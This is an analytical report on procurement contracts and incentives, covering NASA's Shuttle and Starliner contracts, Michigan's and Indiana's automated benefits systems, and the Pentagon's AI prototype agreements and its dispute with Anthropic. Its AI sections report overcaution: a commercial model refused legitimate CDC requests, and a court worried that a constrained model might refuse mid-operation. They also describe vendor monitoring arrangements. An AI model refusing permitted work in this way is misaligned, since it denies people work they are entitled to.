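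The savings bonus gave United Space Alliance a financial reason to resist tests, which it would not have had under pure cost reimbursement. These figures do not include the company's reasons for caution, such as the risk of losing the contract and its employees' concern for the crews. The wiring inspections suggest that those reasons mattered.

NASA handled this better in its solid rocket motor contract, which offered no bonus for coming in below the target cost. Officials deliberately left the bonus out because they believed the supplier's workforce was already as small as it could safely be. Half of the award fee depended on safety and mission assurance. An agency paying for a custom AI system on cost-reimbursement terms could copy these terms and add a minimum safety score that good marks elsewhere cannot offset. The agency would still need people who could judge whether the vendor deserved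 its score.

Reimbursement can also continue after the work ends. SpaceNews reported that NASA paid $511 million in July 2012, the year after the last Shuttle flight, to cover a shortfall in United Space Alliance's pension fund, because the contract made NASA responsible for it. The payment was eleven times the penalty for Columbia.

### Buying flights on Starliner at a fixed price

After the Shuttle retired in 2011, American astronauts depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station. NASA decided to buy crew transport from private companies instead of owning another vehicle. In 2014, it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Each company would develop its own spacecraft, get NASA to certify it as safe for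 people, and then fly crews to the station.

Under its fixed-price contract, Boeing has had to absorb most of Starliner's extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that Boeing also reported growing losses on fixed-price work for the Defense Department, including a training jet and a tanker aircraft.

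Boeing had a financial incentive to find Starliner's faults on the ground, because it might have to pay for repeat flights. The first uncrewed test, in December 2019, still revealed two software coding errors and an unexpected loss of communications. The joint review by NASA and Boeing also identified organisational problems in Boeing's work. Boeing flew a second uncrewed test in 2022.

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner's first crewed test on June 5, 2024, for a planned stay of 8 to 14 days at the space station. As Starliner approached the station, propulsion failures caused it to temporarily lose full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered control and docked. NASA later decided the capsule was not safe enough to bring the astronauts home, so it returned empty in September. Wilmore and Williams came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

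NASA released its investigation report on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (testing that equipment can withstand the conditions it will meet), poor leadership and a breakdown in working culture. They made 61 formal recommendations to complete before the next crewed flight (Byrne, 2026). Engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster problems when the report came out, according to Aerospace America.

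Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, put much of the blame on the agency. In a letter to staff that SpacePolicyOnline quotes, he wrote that mistakes in contract management and oversight went back to the start of the programme. NASA had adopted a "limited-touch" approach to buying and managing the spacecraft, and so never learned enough about it to certify it with confidence.

The type of contract probably mattered mainly through its effect on oversight. Under a fixed price for a service, light oversight looks sensible because the vendor owns the design and carries the cost risk, so the buyer has less reason to pay for its own engineers to check the vendor's work. But NASA had also reduced its oversight of the Shuttle programme under a cost-reimbursement contract, so the problem is not unique to fixed-price contracts.

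NASA OIG's June 2026 audit found that the contract gave NASA limited rights to see Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, and that the agency never used them. As a result, it did not fully analyse failures in the simulations. The auditors also found that NASA had accepted unrealistic test schedules and had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. They warned that staff shortages at NASA could weaken oversight further.

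An agency buying AI could easily repeat this by negotiating the right to see a vendor's test results and error logs without having anyone with the time or knowledge to read them. In a commercial purchase, it would often start with less access than NASA had. A data-rights clause is worth paying for only if the agency also budgets for staff to review the data.

NASA's wish to have two companies flying crews also weakened its position. The agency admitted that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. The Space Review reported Isaacman as saying that witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. A fixed price puts pressure on a vendor only if the buyer is prepared to reject the product, and NASA badly wanted Starliner to work.

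NASA also paid more than the original contract required. NASA OIG questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing for additional flights that NASA had authorised too early. It had questioned other payments in 2019, but it reports the amount inconsistently, as $43 million in the summary of its June 2026 audit and as $187 million elsewhere, where it explains that NASA intended the money to speed up Boeing's work and reduce delays. Critics could reasonably call this a partial bailout. A fixed price puts less pressure on a vendor that expects the buyer to help when it falls behind.

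NASA also had losses to cover. Isaacman put the cost of the 2024 flight's problems at 100 times the $2 million threshold for a Type A mishap, or about $200 million. The agency spent another $17 million to move up SpaceX flights in place of planned Starliner flights. These costs are comparable to those an agency bears when its staff have to reopen thousands of benefit applications.

Behind the Black's *NASA trims $768 million from Boeing’s Starliner contract* reports that NASA has since cut the planned flights from six to four, made the other two optional, and reduced the contract's value to about $3.7 billion. The next flight will carry only cargo, and the auditors do not expect NASA to certify Starliner for crews before 2027.

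### Why SpaceX did better under the same kind of contract

SpaceX also worked for NASA under a fixed-price contract, for $1.6 billion less than Boeing. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule in 2020, and the capsule had completed 12 crewed missions by the time of the 2026 audit. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that the auditors noted a variety of technical problems in Dragon's early years. Still, a fixed price alone cannot explain what happened to Starliner.

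The difference may have arisen because SpaceX had other customers for the capsule. It has flown private crews on Dragon, including Isaacman in 2021 and 2024, so a dangerous flight would have lost it other customers' business as well as NASA's. That fits the reputation effect in the worked model. Another possibility is that NASA trusted Boeing more because of its experience and looked less closely at its work. With only two companies to compare, there is no good way to separate these explanations from ordinary differences in engineering and management.

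The first explanation is the more encouraging one for AI, but it does not apply to every fault. Private customers would never notice a fault that affects only the rules of a single state's benefits programme. When an agency buys a widely used product and then has it customised, the vendor may have incentives like SpaceX's for the product and something closer to Boeing's for the customisation.

New Space Economy describes an audit that found firm fixed prices had controlled costs well in NASA's newer contracts for Moon landers. SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6%, and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. But the auditors were concerned that neither company had to include the full set of life-support systems and airlocks in its uncrewed demonstration. NASA would presumably have to pay extra to add that requirement now.

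According to Behind the Black's *NASA's IG*, the auditors recommended that NASA use its contractual right to defer payments for the third Starliner mission until it has certified the spacecraft for crews. An agency buying AI can do much the same by making more of the price depend on tests that the system must pass before acceptance. This also reduces the need to recover money afterwards, which even NASA managed only in small amounts. Choosing the tests is difficult, because an AI system that passes on last year's applications may still fail on this year's.

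## Automated benefits decisions in Michigan and Indiana

Two American states have had failures much like the one in the benefits-screening example. Michigan introduced software in 2013 that wrongly labelled tens of thousands of unemployed people as fraudsters, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. The state ended the contract early and eventually won a net $78 million from IBM.

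Both systems predate today's language models. Michigan's software compared records, while Indiana's system relied on call centres, online forms and scanned documents. Their faults were probably easier to trace than a current AI system's would be, which makes it more worrying that the faults lasted so long.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The software looked for mismatches between the details in a worker's benefits application and those the employer gave. Michigan Public (2015) reported that it then produced a fraud finding very quickly, with no human involved. A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, since an honest worker and employer can easily give different dates for the same job.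 In 2014, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times its yearly average.

People accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding. After that, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public reported in May 2016 that the state's Auditor General had found that many people never received a notice and that only 8% of the findings were upheld on appeal. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who had been eligible for her benefits but received a demand for over $13,000. If that demand was for repayment plus a fourfold penalty, the disputed benefits would have been about $2,600.

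The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93% error rate, comes from a state review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to The Guardian. That is almost 21,000 wrong findings, which is consistent with the roughly 20,000 false accusations that the agency acknowledged to Government Technology. The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and these had a lower but still significant error rate.

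The total is less certain. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases, and the University of Michigan estimates that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. A document on the Maryland General Assembly's website counts 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone, 85% of them wrongly.

The agency had little financial reason to notice. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. The contract terms discussed so far rely on a buyer that loses money when the system fails and therefore complains. Michigan was collecting money from the failure. (A vendor can have a similar interest if its pay depends on denials, as the section on Medicare's WISeR model explains.)

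One vendor, CSG Government Solutions, did report in September 2014 that old cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and were harder to handle, partly because staff were working with data converted from an earlier system. At the time, MiDAS was deciding cases from as far back as 2007. CSG's comments were about the backlog, but they might have prompted someone to check the fraud findings that relied on old data. The agency let the system keep issuing findings without human review for another 11 months, until August 2015.

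Repayment was slow. In May 2017, the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency owed refunds in 13% of the cases it had reversed and had paid $722,093. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. The $20 million settlement came after the claimants had waited nearly nine years. It required the state to refund them more than 100% of what the agency had falsely claimed they owed. The settlement was less than a third of the $69 million in the penalty fund, although that fund also included penalties that people really owed.

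Claimants also sued CSG and two other companies, SAS Institute and FAST Enterprises, along with state officials. The listing for *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, classes the suit as negligence and product liability. The claimants had not signed the state's contracts, so they had to rely on other law. In December 2020, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson ruled that the claims against FAST and CSG should not be dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. He did not decide whether the companies were liable.

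FAST and CSG were still parties when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), almost eight years after the state had stopped the unreviewed findings. Years of legal fees are a cost to a vendor, whatever the result. But the fees come so late, and depend so much on whether anyone sues, that they probably give a vendor little extra reason to test its software before launch.

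### What Indiana's contract measured

Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, had called his state's welfare system the worst in America. On December 27, 2006, the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM under which internet and phone applications would replace most meetings with local caseworkers. IBM and its subcontractors would help process the applications, while the state kept control of policy and final eligibility decisions.

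The contract was more than 160 pages long, with 44 attachments. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016) lists the contract's eight standards for judging IBM's work. One was whether the state found the work satisfactory. Others referred to detailed measures, and IBM had to pay liquidated damages if it missed the targets for some of these. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Judge Vaidik, 2014) gives most of the damages amounts.

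| What the contract measured | When the measure applied | What IBM owed for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching critical stages of the rollout | During the rollout | $150,000 to $350,000 |
| Service in counties still using the old system | During the rollout | $500 to $5,000 |
| Service in modernised counties, including speed | After the full rollout, but 11 of the 20 measures from September 2008 | $500 to $5,000 |
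| Accuracy of processing | After the full rollout | Nothing, because the rollout never finished |
| Federal penalties against the state | After the full rollout, according to IBM | Half of the federal penalty |

The state ended the contract when the new system had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, so the charges for inaccurate processing never took effect. Applicants in the first counties depended on the system from the day it opened, when mistakes were most likely, although an agency can reasonably give a vendor some time to settle in.

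IBM had to pay for late decisions, but the charges were small. The state paid the company about $437 million over three years, or roughly $12 million a month, so a $5,000 charge was about 0.04% of a month's income. The charge for missing a critical stage of the rollout was at least 30 times the charge for missing a service target. NASA's Shuttle contract had a similar imbalance between schedule and safety.

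Late decisions also cost IBM no more than faults in document scanning or performance reporting did. IBM consistently met 19 of 24 indicators, including those for scanning and reporting, but consistently missed the timeliness indicators. The state estimated that IBM processed at least 80,000 of about a million applications late during the 12 months measured.

The penalties gave IBM little reason to fix this, because one extra caseworker's salary would have paid for several of them. The company may also have been losing money. The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract* quotes IBM's lawyer as saying that the company's costs were well above the $10 million a month that the state paid at first. If so, hiring more staff would have increased the loss.

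IBM met 19 of its 24 targets, but applicants still had problems. In July 2009, federal Medicaid officials listed complaints of long waits, unanswered applications, people wrongly losing their coverage, and denials that did not properly explain the right to appeal. Indiana had already sent IBM a list of 36 problems that March. IBM replied that 21 of them were unrelated to any measure in the contract and that six fell under measures not yet in force, so by its count the measures in force covered only nine.

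### Termination and ten years in court

In July 2009, the two sides agreed on a plan with 53 corrective actions. Two months later, the state decided to bring back more face-to-face help in local offices, which it called the hybrid system. It asked IBM to run the new system but could not afford the company's price. On October 15, the state notified IBM that it was terminating the contract for cause. The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010.

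IBM initially won. After a six-week trial in 2012, the judge found no material breach, meaning none serious enough to justify termination for cause, and awarded the company over $62 million. He reasoned in part that IBM had paid the liquidated damages, and that paying was an acceptable alternative to meeting the targets. Under that reasoning, a vendor that can afford the $5,000 may be late as often as it likes.

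The state's Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2016 and found a material breach. Under the contract, liquidated damages did not limit the state's right to terminate, and the state could terminate over a series of breaches even if none was serious enough alone. David cited the repeated lateness and the state's dissatisfaction, which IBM's own witnesses had called reasonable. He also rejected the 2008 recession and floods as excuses, because the contract had let IBM request changes for a recession and give notice of a natural disaster, and IBM had done neither. Without the two termination clauses, the small penalties might have been most of what the state could recover.

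In August 2017, a new trial judge, Heather Welch, set the state's damages at $128 million, the maximum under the contract's liability caps of $125 million for direct damages and $3 million for consequential damages. According to the Indiana Court of Appeals, over $103 million of the direct damages covered the higher cost of subcontractors after IBM left. The rest mainly covered maintenance, overtime, office leases and consultants.

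The subcontractors cost more largely because the state switched them to fixed payments. Callahan and Davies (2017) report in *Judge* that IBM had paid the subcontractors through incentives, and that Welch thought the new deals corrected shortcomings that had led to the problems.

The contract capped direct damages at the greater of $125 million and the fees the state had paid in the 12 months before its claim. The state argued for a cap of $158 million, based on the year before it gave notice of termination. The Court of Appeals used the year before the state sued, which was seven months after the notice, and the fees for that year were lower. The higher cap could have mattered if the state had also won the $36.5 million it wanted for new staff, but the courts rejected that claim. An agency with a similar clause should probably demand damages in the termination letter.

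The state in turn owed IBM $9.5 million for computer equipment it had kept, $40 million for taking over IBM's subcontracts, and about $311,000 for extra work. The contract set the $40 million price, so Indiana had to pay to keep the service running after IBM had broken the contract. Subtracting these debts left IBM owing $78,178,109. Justice David (2019) upheld the award in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*.

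The Indiana Supreme Court issued the last ruling, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, in October 2019. It decided only the date when interest on the state's debt to IBM began. The state's lawyers then said IBM owed the state a total of $96 million, including interest, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court reduces interest for IBM in dispute with state*.

Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented in 2019 because he considered the hybrid system a different, more expensive service that IBM had never agreed to provide. He would have treated its extra costs as consequential damages, subject to the $3 million cap. If the court had treated the entire $125 million that way, Indiana would instead have owed IBM nearly $47 million. A vendor selling AI under the standard federal commercial clause, which excludes consequential damages, would have a strong incentive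 to make the same argument.

Slaughter also warned that vendors would either avoid Indiana or charge more to cover the risk. As in the worked model, a higher price can be worth paying if it leads the vendor to take more care. But the managers who decided in 2008 how many caseworkers to hire could hardly have predicted a judgment in 2017, and some had probably moved on by then. A smaller penalty, reliably imposed within a few months, might have done more for applicants.

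### Why IBM owed damages and Michigan paid claimants

The most obvious difference between the two cases is who could claim their losses under a contract. Indiana had a contract with IBM and could show what it spent to replace the service. In Michigan, the people who lost the most had no contract with any vendor. The state would have found it awkward to claim that the software had harmed it when the software had filled its penalty fund, at least until it had to pay the settlement. If the vendors had promised to cover claims from wrongly accused people, the state could have shifted the cost of the settlement to them, though a federal vendor may also have legal protections, as the section on Evolv explains.

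The Indiana judgment repaid the state's costs, but it too paid nothing directly to people who had gone without food stamps or medical care.

Control over the rules also mattered, but less than one might expect. Michigan ended the unreviewed findings by changing its own policy, so a vendor could argue that the software had only followed the state's policy. IBM made a similar argument, and on the day of the termination Daniels himself had blamed "a flawed concept". The argument failed because IBM had accepted the design and promised to deliver a service based on it. A company that supplies only software would have a better chance of winning with this argument, because it can say that the customer chose how to use the product. An agency that wants to hold its vendor responsible for wrong decisions should therefore buy the processing of applications as a service, with stated limits on errors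 and delays.

Michigan had also put its system, MiDAS, into full use and let it issue findings without human review for 22 months. That would make it harder for the state to claim later that the vendors had failed to deliver what it ordered. Indiana never reached the final stage of its rollout, but the state still gave IBM useful evidence. A senior official gave the company mostly nines and tens out of ten in a 2008 satisfaction survey, and the state added $178 million of work to the contract. The Supreme Court decided that praise from earlier years was weak evidence of IBM's performance in 2009. The trial judge had given the state's positive comments more weight, so an agency with doubts about a system should put them in writing before approving the next stage.

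Indiana first tested its system in a 12-county pilot, which began in October 2007. A state team checked the service centres, document handling and application processing. Problems appeared immediately, and the official in charge had already complained to IBM in June, before the pilot opened, about "tens of thousands of calls unanswered". The state knew about the problems and could have stopped the expansion, but it approved 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May. A rule against expanding until the pilot counties met a minimum standard for speed and accuracy would have protected more people than the penalties did.

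A small test would have revealed the problem in Michigan. The error rate was 93%, so a caseworker who rechecked 20 of the computer's findings could have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong. A contract could require that check before the agency sends its first letters and every month afterwards, with someone outside the agency's fraud unit choosing the cases.

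## The Pentagon's prototype agreements with four AI companies

In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each for prototypes. All four companies develop large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The department used other transaction agreements (OTs), which have no default terms for defects or damages. Much less is public about these agreements than about Indiana's contract with IBM, which set out standards and remedies in detail.

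In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its model, Claude. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. The dispute shows what a vendor can lose by insisting on a safety term.

### How a prototype agreement works

Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code authorizes the department to make these agreements. As the law stood in 2025, the simplest way for a project to qualify was for a "nontraditional defense contractor" to play a significant part in it. Broadly, that means a company with no recent contract under the government's full cost-accounting rules. A project run mainly by small businesses could also qualify. Otherwise, the companies had to pay at least a third of the cost, unless a senior official found that exceptional circumstances justified the agreement.

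Companies that sell mostly to commercial customers can usually qualify as nontraditional, so an AI vendor may not have to share any of the cost. A vendor that did pay a third of all costs would pay a third of the cost of any extra testing. In the worked model, it would choose the efficient amount of safety spending only if it also bore a third of the harm.

If the department chose the vendor competitively and the vendor completes the prototype successfully, the department can award it a production contract without another competition. The chance of much larger sales gives the vendor a strong reason to make the prototype succeed, but only by the agreement's measure of success.

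Under an ordinary federal contract, the Contract Disputes Act lets a vendor bring claims, although the vendor usually has to keep working in the meantime and can expect only money at the end. The Act does not apply to OTs (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The parties may copy its procedures into their agreement, but they don't have to, and their rights to terminate or to claim a remedy depend on what they negotiated.

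AI companies tend to like this flexibility. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its usual contract law, and that they preferred agreements they could negotiate quickly and revise during the work. He recommends that Congress let the department use OTs more widely. That would probably bring in more vendors, but it would also leave more safety terms to the bargaining skill of whoever signs for the government.

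### What the 2025 agreements required

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards on July 14, 2025. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows for military, intelligence and business uses. In these workflows, an AI system carries out a series of steps on its own.

The public knows more about the terms because a news outlet sued for them. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reporters describe more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had to do far more than hand over software:

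| Duty | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | Give feedback on the department's AI strategy and brief it on the performance of current models and likely future ones. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations |
| Risk forecasting | Predict the risks of upcoming models and features, and run "threat ideation" exercises |
| Tabletop exercises | Send engineers and policy experts to work through simulated scenarios with officials |
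| Training | Hold seminars and briefings, including several by Google on responsible AI |

Risk forecasting is the closest item in this list to a safety duty, and it could be valuable if the companies are candid. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She also thinks their forecasts have offered little evidence and have emphasised speculative dangers over ordinary ones. Her objection seems strongest for faults that could lose the vendor a production contract, such as a prototype that misreads satellite images. A company risks much less by warning that future models in general may help hackers.

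The Intercept does not mention any payment schedule, warranty, liability cap or indemnity in the agreements. Such terms may be in the redacted passages, or the parties may have left them out. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, the government also redacted its descriptions of the products and services it later added to the agreements. The public record therefore does not show whether a company would owe anything if its prototype failed.

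More is known about testing because of Anthropic's later lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had been using a special version of Claude for national security work since March 2025, through other companies' platforms. Before approving each new model, the department and the cloud companies that host it test it on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the results with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise these tests.

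Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

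This arrangement keeps Anthropic away from classified prompts for good reasons, but it also means that no penalty could get the company to monitor its model in military use. The department has to do that itself or pay someone else with the right clearances.

### The disputed clause on refusals

Language models have built-in safeguards that make them refuse some requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003, that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

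An OpenAI spokesperson said that the department had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final agreement did not include it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time. A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might be a draft but could not explain why the department had released it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later. A department spokesperson added that the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

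OpenAI's denial is plausible, since drafts sometimes get mixed up with final contracts and the company was specific about what happened. But outsiders can't check it yet. The agreement OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text in that section.

Although the proposal was rejected, the phrase shows what the department was asking for. The Intercept quotes Khlaaf as saying that it probably meant few or no safeguards. The department may instead have wanted to avoid excessive refusals, which are a real defect. A health agency has to be able to ask about dangerous diseases, but in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

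The wording would still have been a poor way to deal with this, because a target for refusals alone rewards a vendor for removing useful safeguards along with the annoying ones. The department could instead have listed the kinds of task the model must perform and the kinds it must refuse, and tested both.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The department's dispute with Anthropic began in the fall of 2025, during negotiations over a new military platform called GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Both had applied to the department's use of Claude from the start.

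On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the request into a general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Tillipman reports that they had 180 days, which gave them until early July. Hegseth also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. (The General Services Administration has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, which the next section covers.)

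The department mainly argued that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful mission. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes his broader view that military policy cannot be "in the hands of one private company".

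That argument is persuasive even to someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions. Another vendor might set worse ones, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Somebody also has to decide whether phrases such as "mass surveillance" cover difficult cases, perhaps within minutes.

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's restrictions came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company did not think Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and it believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

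The argument about reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic's objection was partly moral and partly about gaps in the law. The weapons restriction worked like a manufacturer's load limit. A vendor that must permit every lawful use may spend more to make its product safe for the riskiest ones, provided it bears some of the losses when the product fails. No public evidence shows that the department asked any of the four companies to accept more liability in return for wider use.

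Anthropic had little power to enforce its restrictions. Lin describes them as purely contractual, since the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a use. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond these restrictions. The company had also received a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force. Still, a government promise to follow a rule is a real constraint, and the department did not want to make that promise.

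On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

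### The designation and the courts

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designations followed in early March. They rested on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, when he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

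Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched from Claude to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. By comparison, IBM's failure in Indiana cost it a net $78 million before interest, and no safety failure by an AI vendor discussed here has led to a public penalty.

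The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to companies and the first designation |
| April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued |
| August 27 | District court in San Francisco | Ruled that the measures before it were unlawful |
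| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The first law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. Government lawyers had dropped the claim that the company could access installed models and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

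The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges treated the unpredictability of AI itself as a reason for the department to worry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

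Those two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

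The majority's concern about shutdowns deserves some weight, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the vendor intervening. But that risk comes from how a company trains its model. Making or dropping a promise by the department not to use Claude for certain purposes would not change whether the model refuses requests. Better testing would address the problem more directly.

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. For now, the second designation stands,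 while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to other companies.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to put its models on classified networks. The company published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three "red lines", the same two as Anthropic's plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, but accepted that the department could use its system for "all lawful purposes".

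The two companies protected their limits in different ways.

| | Claude on military systems | OpenAI's classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on use** | Contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to existing law and department policy |
| **Safeguards after installation** | Anthropic cannot change them | OpenAI runs and updates them in the cloud |
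| **Vendor's view of use** | None | OpenAI expects to be able to verify that its limits hold |
| **Vendor's staff** | Respond to the department's feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |

OpenAI's approach looks better for safety spending, at least in principle. A contractual ban costs a vendor almost nothing, but it provides no information about what the model is doing. OpenAI has committed to running classifiers, programs that flag or block certain uses, and to assigning skilled staff to the work. It has not published who pays for this, so it is unclear whether the company would gain by doing less. An amendment obtained by The Intercept has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted the entire section.

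The legal protection looks weaker. Tillipman argues that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and so left the government to interpret them. On March 2, after a public backlash, the company announced a new clause stating that the department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that this may not cover information about Americans that the system produces while doing something else. OpenAI believes the agreement holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later, but the published extracts are too short to confirm that.

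OpenAI also says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, but by then the prohibited use would already have happened. A right to terminate is also weaker when the customer depends heavily on the product, because the government might not let the vendor leave. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate substitute.

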